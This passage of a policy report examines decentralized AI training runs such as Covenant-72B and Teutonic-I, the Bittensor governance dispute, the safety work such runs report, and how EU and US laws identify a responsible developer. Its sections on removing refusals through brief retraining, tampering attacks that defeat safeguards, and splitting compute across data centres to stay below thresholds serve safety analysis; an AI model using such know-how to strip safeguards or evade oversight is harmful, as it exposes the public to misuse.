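Bittensor is a network that pays people in its token, TAO, for work on AI. It consists of subnets, each with its own task, owner and token. Covenant AI ran three of them and trained Covenant-72B on subnet 3, which was called Templar at the time.

On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI said it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that nobody controls the network "a lie" and the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly approve changes to the network's software. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked.

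He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending payments to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling network tokens to put pressure on the company. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

Steeves answered the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of any other TAO holder. He had sold some of the subnets' own tokens because, he said, the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all the payments meant for contributors. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts but said the posts were honest criticism. He did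 not respond to the charge that he controlled the three-person group.

The two accounts of the payments conflict less than they appear to. Steeves himself explained that buying and selling a subnet's token changes the payments it receives. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, even without a switch to turn the payments off. His claim about destroyed payments also has some support. The TAO Daily, a news site sympathetic to Bittensor, reported on 1 April, before the quarrel became public, that subnet 3 was destroying 95% to 100% of them.

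The charge Steeves left unanswered matters more for accountability. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that a new site called Tao Papers had published documents from several whistleblowers on the day Covenant AI left. The site claims that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers approved them within minutes. The site is not a neutral source, since it appeared in the middle of a dispute, but part of its claim rests on public ledger records that others can check. If the claim is right, one person could in practice change the software that every run on the network depends on.

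Both men had money at stake. BlockEden.xyz reported that Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth some $10 million, as he left. Several owners of other subnets sided with Steeves. One of them, Will Squires, said in The TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* that Steeves had funded Templar, hired its first staff and written its first reward system. Squires was defending Steeves, but his account also suggests that Steeves, the network's co-founder, was involved in the project from the start. Steeves also co-wrote, with Lidin and colleagues, the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

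### Who restarted subnet 3

Steeves predicted that the departure would lead to Bittensor's first subnets that "run headless", meaning with no team in charge. BlockEden.xyz later wrote that this had more or less happened. It said ordinary contributors had restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from public code, without a central operator.

There is better evidence that Steeves, who goes by Const online, restarted subnet 3 himself and took over from its previous coordinator. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reported that he rebuilt it from scratch within four days and renamed it Teutonic. The article quotes his messages about the new design, and he is the first listed author of the finished model.

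Dare still held the subnet's owner key at that point, and Steeves urged people not to buy its network token because Dare might still be able to take money out. The new contest was already running, but Dare was not directing the training, so a regulator who looked only at the ownership record would have misidentified who was in charge.

Bittensor's longer-term response was a proposal, which Dare had reportedly drafted before he left, under which subnet owners lock up network tokens for months or years in return for voting rights and ownership. Both fade unless the owner keeps renewing the lock. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reported that the rule had since taken effect. It may make owners less likely to leave, but it depends on the subnet having an owner.

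### A contest for the lowest loss

Covenant-72B averaged the work of many contributors in every round. Teutonic instead keeps a single best model, the "king", and lets anyone try to beat it. According to dendriteholdings, the contest works as follows:

1. A contributor takes the king and trains it further, using any data, hardware and method they like, as long as the design of the model stays compatible.
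2. The contributor submits the result as a challenger.
3. Both models predict the same passages of 2,048 text tokens. The software picks the passages by a calculation that uses the ledger's record of the submission, so the contributor can't easily choose them.
4. For each passage i, the software calculates the challenger's improvement, dᵢ = L(king, i) − L(challenger, i), where L is the loss.
5. It draws 10,000 random samples from these improvements, with repeats allowed, and averages each one. It then takes a value near the bottom of the 10,000 averages as a cautious estimate of the true improvement.
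6. The challenger becomes king only if this cautious estimate is above 0.0015.

Suppose a challenger improves the loss by 0.004 on average, but the results vary so much between passages that the cautious estimate is only 0.001. The king stays, but a more consistent challenger with a cautious estimate of 0.002 would take over. In the first version of the contest, in April, the king received all the subnet's payments until a challenger beat it.

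The contest for Teutonic-I ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. The challenger won 203 of the 2,163 duels. The best model was the 191st king, from 1 August. It has 8.6 billion weights, although the organisers market it as having 10 billion. It scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for the much larger Covenant-72B.

Contributors could remain anonymous. Hippius' *trainingbot/teutonic-5fuv4371ok-auto92* (2026) shows that in July an account called "trainingbot" uploaded a model with the same design as Teutonic-I to a file store. The model was probably a challenger, and the account name does not identify its owner. The finished model has four named authors: Steeves, Krzysztof Warchoł, Hubert Korzeniewski and Antoni Bombała.

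Nobody can give a full account of what data Teutonic-I was trained on. The organisers used 12 datasets for the contest and adjusted them as the models improved, but they have not named them on the model's page. The winners may have trained on other data. Contributors worked in long chains, each building on the previous winning model and knowing only their own data. Of all the runs, this one spread the developer's job of choosing training data most widely.

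The organisers still steered the result because they chose the test text. A challenger won by predicting that text better, so their choice largely decided what the models would get better at. The organisers could also change the text during the contest.

### The trillion-weight run

In April, Steeves promised that Teutonic would train a model with a trillion weights. He wrote that Covenant AI had needed the whole life of the subnet to reach 72 billion. BlockEden.xyz reported a public commitment to start in the second half of May.

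The run appears never to have begun. The subnet finished a model with 1 billion weights and started one with 3.3 billion, according to The TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. Steeves announced another with 24 billion. The contest for Teutonic-I opened in June at less than a hundredth of the promised size. The planned successor has about 110 billion weights, but the ones on its download page, greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, are still untrained random numbers.

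The contest format may make it harder to reach frontier scale. Averaging combines the work of contributors who train at the same time, but a Teutonic duel keeps one contributor's model and discards the rest. Nine in ten challengers for Teutonic-I lost. Each contributor also has to train the whole model alone, and a trillion-weight model would take far more hardware than most people could rent. Only a few well-equipped organisations would probably still compete, and a regulator could find them more easily.

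Other groups on Bittensor have announced large runs too. Victor reported that Jon Durbin of Chutes, another subnet, had trained a model with 176 billion weights across four sites, so this run also had a named person in charge. The TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* put the run at about 140 steps, whereas Covenant-72B took more than 110,000. Durbin had shown that the software could handle a model of that size, but he was far from having fully trained one.

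### A consortium with many named members

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is planning a shared training run, *Project Tapestry*, in which every participant is identifiable. Institutions in different countries would train one base model together, keep their data private and build their own versions of it. The participants include BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia and Stony Brook University in the United States.

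In the first trial, which finished on 1 September 2026, four sites in three countries trained shared models by exchanging only weights. When they halved the number of exchanges but kept the total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The site in India had more computing power than the one in Australia and finished processing its data first, so it took in only a couple of its partner's updates. The Alliance plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale effort would follow in summer 2027 or later, if the Alliance can find the chips, data and money.

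The AI Alliance says Tapestry will have "no single authority over the run", but its plan also calls for "centralized technical integration". Under the provisional structure it has published, one working group would choose the starting model and define how members' training changes the shared weights, which is much of a coordinator's job. The roadmap also includes setting up a legal entity, which regulators could contact. Tapestry would face the problem of many hands, since its members would have to agree which of them was responsible for what.

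### What it would take to have no coordinator

None of these runs lacked a coordinator. Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I did without approval of contributors, and Teutonic-I also did without a common training method. Several other forms of control would have to disappear as well:

1. Nobody could be able to rewrite the rules alone. The code would have to be fixed, or a change would have to need the consent of so many independent people that no small group could push it through. On Bittensor, three signers are enough.
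2. Scoring would have to pass to many independent validators, with test text that no organiser could swap during the run.
3. Contributors would have to merge and store the model themselves. Pluralis used its own machines for the merging, and Covenant AI relied on Cloudflare for the exchange of files.
4. No founder or large investor could be able to starve the run of payments by selling network tokens.
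5. Admission would have to work without a service like the Authorizer, which one company can close.

Each of these steps would make training harder. Covenant AI rescued a stalled run by changing a setting, Teutonic's organisers adjusted their test text as the models improved, and Pluralis kept unreliable machines away from the averaging. A run with fixed rules could do these things only if its designers had foreseen the problems. A mistake in a bigger run would waste more money, so people paying for a frontier-scale model would have a strong reason to keep someone in charge.

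A coordinator can still steer a run long after losing the power to stop it. Pluralis could have stopped its run at any time, but Covenant AI probably could not have been sure of stopping its own, because every contributor held a full copy of the model. If the company had quit halfway through, others with enough chips could have continued from the last copy, though someone would have had to take over the rules and the scoring, as Steeves did on subnet 3.

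## Who would do the safety work that a developer normally does?

If a model had no developer, outsiders could still test the finished model thoroughly and train their own copies to refuse harmful requests. But they could not remove dangerous material from a training run that had already finished, or recall the model if it did harm. All the open training runs so far have had organisers who could have done much of this work but have reported very little of it.

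| Task | What it takes | When it has to happen | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting data | Control over the text that the model reads | Before and during pretraining | Only by offering a filter or filtered text in advance |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | The weights, chips and good test questions | At any time, but ideally before release | Yes, once the weights are public |
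| Safety post-training | The weights, chips and examples of good answers | After pretraining | Yes, but only on their own copy |
| Handling incidents | A view of how people use the model, and the power to repair or withdraw it | After release | They can report harm but not withdraw the model |

### What the organisers of open runs reported

The next table lists the safety work reported for Covenant-72B (by Lidin and colleagues), Pluralis-8B (by Avraham and colleagues) and Teutonic-I (by dendriteholdings). Where an entry is "None reported", someone may still have done the work without writing it up.

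| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Teutonic-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | A public collection of web pages, then a curated mix | A public collection of educational web pages | Each contributor's own choice |
| Removal of dangerous material | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Training to refuse | None reported | None reported | None reported |
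| Channel for reporting harm | None reported, though the paper gives an e-mail address | None reported; automatic alerts cover faults in training | None reported |

The Teutonic-I organisers are the most candid of the three, stating on the model's page that "no safety alignment is documented" and that the model may produce false, biased or harmful text. They advise anyone who deploys it to add evaluation, moderation, access controls and human oversight. The advice is sound, but it leaves most of the developer's remaining work to people the organisers don't know, who are free to ignore it.

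Covenant AI also turned its base model into a chat assistant through 57,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The examples came from public collections and covered chat, code, mathematics and science. Some may have contained refusals, so the model could have learned to refuse a few things without anyone planning it. The team then ran 13 tests of ability. On one that measures how precisely a model follows instructions, the assistant scored 64.7%, compared with 40.7% for the chat version of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. None of the 13 measured whether it would follow a harmful instruction. The assistant's download page, 1Covenant's *Covenant-72B-Chat*, describes the fine-tuning and the scores but mentions no safety tests.

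All three teams have a reasonable defence, because they wanted to show that shared training works and their models are far weaker than many that people can already download. Avraham and colleagues say they were not trying to produce a leading model. A dangerous-capability test on Pluralis-8B would probably have found little, but nothing in the three training systems would make anyone run such a test on a stronger model either. Contributors earned rewards or rankings for computing work and for better predictions, so safety depended entirely on whether the organisers chose to spend their own time on it.

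### Keeping dangerous text out of training

Someone has to select the data before the model trains on it, because a model picks up most of its factual knowledge from pretraining text and researchers have no reliable way to remove a piece of knowledge afterwards.

The best evidence of what careful selection can achieve comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The team included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without biology that might help someone build a weapon. They designed a filter with two stages:

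1. Software searches every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words go straight into the training set. About 92% of the main collection passed this way.
2. A small classifier, which learned from about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and decides which ones really concern the unwanted topics.

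The team erred on the side of removing too much. For the main collection, they skipped the second stage and dropped everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents. In one version, for a short final phase of training, they used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of weapons-related biology, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of risky biology text, which took 10,000 steps, or about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier kinds of safeguard.

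A determined attacker could train for longer, since the chips are cheap to rent, but O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contains only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

A filtered model could still answer questions well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what it had never learned, though the person using it could run the same search. An attack that combined retraining with a passage to read defeated every defence the researchers tried. They tested only small models, with multiple-choice questions.

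Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other teams had removed toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because detailed scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents doesn't learn the facts, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

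Covenant AI could have applied the same filter with little extra compute. It trained Covenant-72B mainly on DCLM, the same public collection of web pages that O'Brien and colleagues used. They estimated that the classifier needed 0.83% as much compute as training their model. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Covenant-72B was trained on twice as much text, so filtering that text would have taken about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute for the training run. Because the company supplied all the text, it could have filtered it in one place.

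Pluralis also chose the text for its training run, a collection that other researchers had already filtered for educational value. A clear explanation of how viruses spread might well pass that filter, though.

A commercial developer has used data selection as a safeguard. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) put the model in the 3-trillion-weight class. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

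Moonshot's filtering removed much less ability than the biology filter did. A likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which the company wanted its model to do well. Still, the filtering took effect before anyone outside could download the model, and no outsider could have done the same later. Outsiders would also struggle to check exactly what the company removed, because they would need to see the data.

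The difficulty grows when contributors choose their own data, as they did for Teutonic-I. The best model was the 191st in a chain of winners, each built on the one before. Even if the first 100 winners had all filtered their text, the 101st could have trained on unfiltered web pages, and every later model would have inherited whatever it learned. A few unfiltered documents would probably have little effect, given how much retraining the filtered models withstood in the biology experiment, but contributors were free to use any amount of text.

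A network without a coordinator could still use filtered data if its designers chose the text in advance and wrote it into the protocol. Outsiders could help by publishing filters, and O'Brien and colleagues have released their code. The network would also need a way to make contributors use only that text, which Covenant-72B's scoring system could not guarantee.

### Testing a model without its maker

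Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can test an open-weight model without asking permission or knowing who made it. At 16 bits per weight, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes, which fits easily on one server with eight data-centre chips.

Makers of open models routinely test each other's work this way. Lidin and colleagues downloaded INTELLECT-1, Consilience, two LLaMA-2 models and another open model called K2, and ran the same tests on them as on their own. Consilience's unusual design didn't work with their usual software, so they ran it with a different program.

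Governments can do this work too. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, ran downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers and reported that they were much easier to turn to malicious tasks than leading American models were. Staff of the UK institute worked on *Deep Ignorance*, which also attacked models that another research group had published. Those models' makers had filtered out harmful text, but the paper found that this did not consistently help the models resist retraining.

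Outsiders who have the weights can test more than they could through a company's website. They can retrain the model to find out what a hostile user could get from it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own models. This is probably the more important test for an open-weight model, because a hostile user can retrain it too.

Good tests are still hard to write. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on a widely used exam about risky biology by always picking the longest of four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. A careless tester could easily mistake a model's familiarity with how people write exams for dangerous knowledge.

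Missing files can also hinder testing. Teutonic-I's organisers published the weights without the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers a model reads. They acknowledge that nobody can run the model properly until someone identifies and publishes the matching one. Running it also requires custom code from its makers, which a careful tester would want to inspect first. A company that wanted customers would fix such problems quickly, but an anonymous group might not.

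Outside testers usually come too late to prevent a release. A company can test a model while it still holds the only copy. In the Covenant-72B run, every contributor held a full copy from the start, so the organisers could never have tested the finished model privately. But they published intermediate versions, and Templar Research invited readers to follow the model on the repository Hugging Face during training. An outsider could have warned the organisers halfway through, and Covenant AI would then have had to decide whether to change the data or stop.

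Pluralis had a better opportunity to test the model's safety. It alone could assemble the complete model, its machines saved a copy every 500 steps, and a public dashboard showed the model's accuracy on standard exams during training. The company could easily have added an exam on risky biology, then paused the run or kept the weights private if the results were alarming.

Testers also lose the training records. When a model answers a question correctly, they need to know whether that question was in the training data. Teutonic-I's organisers have not said whether they checked for this, and checking now would be very hard because contributors chose their data separately. Records also help explain results. O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the gaps in their models' knowledge to the filter because they had trained an unfiltered model for comparison. An outsider with only the final weights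 might find that a model has dangerous knowledge without learning where it came from or how to keep it out of the next run.

The greatest loss when a model has no identifiable developer is the power to act on a bad test result. In 2025, Anthropic and other developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic controlled its model, Claude Opus 4, so it could impose the safeguards on every user. The US government's testers could publish their findings about DeepSeek's models, but they could not impose safeguards on the copies people had already downloaded.

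A network could try to build safety testing into training. Validators might test each new version and refuse to continue training if it failed. Somebody would have to write the tests, though, and the most informative questions about weapons may be dangerous to publish. A company or a government can keep such questions secret, but a network that lets anyone become a validator would have to give them to strangers or settle for harmless, less informative ones.

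### Adding refusals afterwards

A volunteer could give a base model the safety training its makers left out. The volunteer would download the weights, collect harmful requests with examples of good refusals, train the model on these examples and upload the result. This needs far less computing power than pretraining, and a university laboratory could do it.

After the upload, however, the original model would still be online, and anyone who wanted help with a crime could download it instead of the new one. Removing the original would not solve this, because others may have copied it. At least one other Hugging Face account hosts the Covenant-72B base model, with much the same description that Lidin and colleagues gave it.

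Even someone who had only the safer version could undo the training. O'Brien and colleagues write that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently defeat existing protections against tampering. They quote an earlier finding that further training rarely alters what a model can do and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over its existing abilities, so a little more training brings them back.

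Further training can remove a model's safeguards by accident. One of the stronger methods the team tested was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal calculations. It initially worked about as well as filtering. But when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents, the protection quickly disappeared. The filtered models gained no harmful knowledge.

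Data filtering and circuit breaking work best together. Circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage in their prompt, which filtering could not do. An outsider could add circuit breaking to a model already trained on filtered data, but could not do the filtering.

Refusals added by volunteers would still be useful, though they would do little to stop someone determined to misuse the model. Most people who use a chatbot don't want to retrain it, and a version that handles questions about suicide or poisons sensibly would protect them. Whoever offers the model to the public would have to choose that version.

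This would be different in a network like the one Long proposed, where nobody could download the complete model. If the participants agreed to add refusals, every user would get them, as with a company's private model. But if the participants decided against it, outsiders would have no copy of the model to improve themselves.

A network could also share the work of post-training. Templar Research said that Covenant was building a platform to reward contributors for generating attempts at problems, which a model could learn from through reinforcement learning. In principle, the same method could train a model to refuse certain requests. But somebody would have to decide which requests it should refuse and write a program to score its answers. That person would be doing an important part of a developer's job, even if other people supplied all the chips.

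### Reporting and fixing incidents

A company that runs its own model can see what users ask and how the model answers. If the model gives several people cleaning advice that would produce a poisonous gas if followed, the company can find the conversations, identify the version responsible, correct it and switch every user to the corrected version. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, and such a company has most of the information it needs to do so.

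With an open-weight model, different people hold these pieces of information. A user sees a bad answer but may not know which model produced it, especially if an app gives the model another name. A company that hosts the model may have records of the conversation. Someone who runs the model on their own computer may be the only person who sees what it produces, and they will not report it if they are using the model to commit a crime.

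The organisers of the open runs have set up few ways for people to report problems they notice. Lidin and colleagues give one e-mail address for correspondence about their paper. On the base model's page, they provide benchmark scores and technical details but no contact for safety problems. A researcher who found a serious fault could still write to a named author, but this would be impossible if the organisers were anonymous.

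Public incident databases can replace some of a developer's safety work. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and collects press coverage of harm involving AI. Such databases can reveal a pattern that no single user would notice, and they don't need the developer's help. But they depend on somebody recognising the harm and linking it to a model, so they are likely to miss private misuse. Their editors also can't correct or withdraw a model.

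Volunteers could publish a corrected version of the model, as programmers do for faulty open-source software. This should work well for accidents, because people who run an assistant for customers do not want it to recommend poisonous mixtures and so have a strong reason to install the correction. It works badly for deliberate misuse, because the people causing the harm will keep the old version. In those cases, incident reports can warn likely victims and help the police, but they cannot lead to a recall.

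Incidents can also occur during training, and Pluralis had a good deal of software to monitor for them. The software alerted staff when a stage of the model lost too many machines, when training stalled or when the prediction error began to climb. It could also detect contributors who submitted forged progress reports and record their identities so that they could be excluded. These alerts concerned the health of the run and would not have shown that the model had learned something dangerous.

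Even so, Pluralis could not always establish what had happened. Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors' machines left at once. The prediction error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues do not identify the cause, but suggest that an owner may have withdrawn the machines or that a cloud service or network may have failed. The team had no direct access to contributors' machines and did not know many of the 176 people and organisations that operated them. This incident was harmless, but investigators would have faced the same obstacles if a group of contributors had tampered with the model. Without Pluralis, they would also have lacked its records.

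## Whom do AI safety laws hold responsible?

AI safety laws hold the developer responsible, but they define the developer differently. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the European market. California and New York put duties on whoever trains a very large model or starts its training. All three laws could apply to the known coordinator of a shared training run if the run were big enough. If nobody coordinated it, the EU might have no one to regulate, and the two states could hold only the person who started it responsible.

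### The provider in EU law

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Giving the model away still counts as placing it on the market, but only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A model that a hobbyist releases for free may therefore fall outside the Act.

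The same party must meet both conditions. A company like OpenAI does, but in a shared training run one group may train the model and another may publish it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these definitions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³) and Consilience (2.9 × 10²³) are above that threshold, and INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below it. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

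The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. Providers of these models have more to do:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
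| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

A provider qualifies for the open-source column only if it lets anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model for free, publishes the weights, and explains the model's design and use. A research-only licence does not qualify, although the provider may forbid specific dangerous uses. Paying contributors in network tokens probably doesn't disqualify a project, because the European Commission's examples of charging all concern what users pay or give up.

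Open training projects usually give their weights away, so most of them would fall into the category with the fewest duties. The justification in the Act is that publication brings transparency. But outsiders can't work out the training data from the weights, so a summary of training content is still compulsory. That summary would be very hard to write for Teutonic-I, whose contributors chose their own data. The guidelines are more lenient when information about training data is missing, but only for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, a year before the Teutonic-I contest ended.

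A provider that knows its model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, possibly before training starts. The provider can argue that the model is nevertheless not among the most advanced, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review.

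### Consortia, uploads and modified models

The guidelines include an example close to a shared training run. If a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is "usually" the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The European Commission would decide case by case. On this reading, Covenant AI was probably the provider of Covenant-72B, even though the contributors were anonymous. Project Tapestry's provider would be either a coordinator or the project's planned legal entity.

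The example assumes that a collaborative exists separately from the people doing the work and can commission and release a model, so it helps little with a network whose members never formed an organisation.

A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains responsible for it under these rules, and the repository does not become the provider. For example, Covenant AI would remain responsible for a model it developed and put on Hugging Face. The guidelines have no matching example for a person who uploads a model that somebody else made.

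Some developers may try to avoid the Act by keeping their models out of Europe. If a developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. If the original developer has not clearly done so, it is the provider as soon as the product reaches the EU market, even if it supplied the model only outside the EU.

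People who alter a model can also become providers. Under the Commission's test, they do if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Covenant-72B, a third is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tuning that turned it into a chat assistant took 6 × 72 billion × 14.8 billion, or about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is one twenty-fifth of that threshold. An outsider who did the same fine-tuning would not have become a provider under this test. Someone who removed a model's refusals with a few hundred steps of training would be even further below the threshold.

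The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet this test today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The test works poorly for a long chain of small changes. If ten unconnected people improve a model in turn, each adding 10% to the computing power used to train it so far, the final model will have used 2.6 times as much as the original. Yet nobody will have added as much as a third of the computing power used for any earlier version. Teutonic-I grew through such a chain, though it had organisers who could count as its provider. Without organisers, a chain like this could produce a very different model that nobody in particular had to document or test.

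### Counting the computing power of many contributors

A pooled training run can exceed the EU thresholds even if each contributor did only a little of the work. When a developer averages several sets of weights, the guidelines count the compute used to train all of them. If twenty contributors each used 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined model would count as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act would presume that it poses systemic risk.

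It is less clear how to count work that the network discarded. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts all computing power that contributed to a model's abilities. This includes computing power used to generate private synthetic training text, even text the developer discarded, but not failed experiments that only taught people something. A losing challenger in a contest like Teutonic's resembles both discarded text and a failed experiment. The Teutonic-I contest had about 10.7 duels for every win. In a larger contest with the same ratio, if every entry took equal computing power and the winners used 10²⁴ FLOP, counting the losers would bring the total to just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

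Rules for data centres are easier to dodge. The policy writer Dean Ball discussed American proposals to make data centres verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power for a very large training run in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional. A customer could divide the run among three or four data centres and stay below the limit at each. Ball wasn't much worried that leading companies would do this, but thought someone else might.

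Governments could respond by having cloud companies share information about large customers, as Transformer suggested. This should work against one customer who splits an order among several companies, since that customer pays all the bills. But in a permissionless training run, the machines may belong to separate people with separate accounts, so there would be no common customer to find.

### What the EU's AI Office can do to a provider

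The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

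Most of this depends on having a provider. Without one, the AI Office could still test an open-weight model, but it could not order anyone to fix a problem.

The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a complaint channel for companies that build on a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A contributor to an open training run might notice something alarming, but would know only what had happened on their own machine.

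Under the Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate from the provider. Regulators can contact the representative instead of the provider, according to RGPD's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and inform the AI Office. The representative is therefore a useful contact and source of warnings, but doesn't replace the developer. The requirement also depends on there being a provider to sign the mandate, and it doesn't apply to open-source models below the systemic-risk level.

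Companies that build products on a model with no identifiable developer would still answer to a regulator. Under the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office supervises most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. A national authority would therefore normally supervise a firm that sold a chatbot based on such a model. The firm would have duties for the chatbot itself, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, but it would not have to redo the tests that the model's provider should have carried out.

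### Training, or initiating the training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

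Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to them. A small company that coordinated a frontier-scale pooled training run would therefore have legal duties but would not face those fines for ignoring them.

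California's definition covers a person who "initiated the training", which arguably includes whoever launches a network that later runs without a coordinator. Unlike the EU's definition, it does not require that person to also place the model on the market. The person who launched the network might then have to report any critical incident they discovered, even if they could no longer change or stop the network. But the duty to publish information arises when a developer releases a model, so it might never apply to someone who launched the network and left before the release.

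The condition about computing power is harder to apply. It probably exists to exempt people who make small changes to somebody else's large model. In a pooled run, each contributor may use only a small part of the 10²⁶ FLOP, while the founder supplies the code and perhaps no chips. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider plainly uses them. A court could decide that a founder uses contributors' chips in the same sense, but the definition does not settle the question.

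New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and $500 million revenue test. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It would be about as hard to apply as California's to a training run that nobody coordinates.

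### Washington's reliance on companies

Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier models. A pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines a developer much more broadly, as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce. The author of a training protocol could well qualify. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027.

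Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A court can order a company not to release a model, but it is less clear whom the court would order if the model came from a network with no one in charge.

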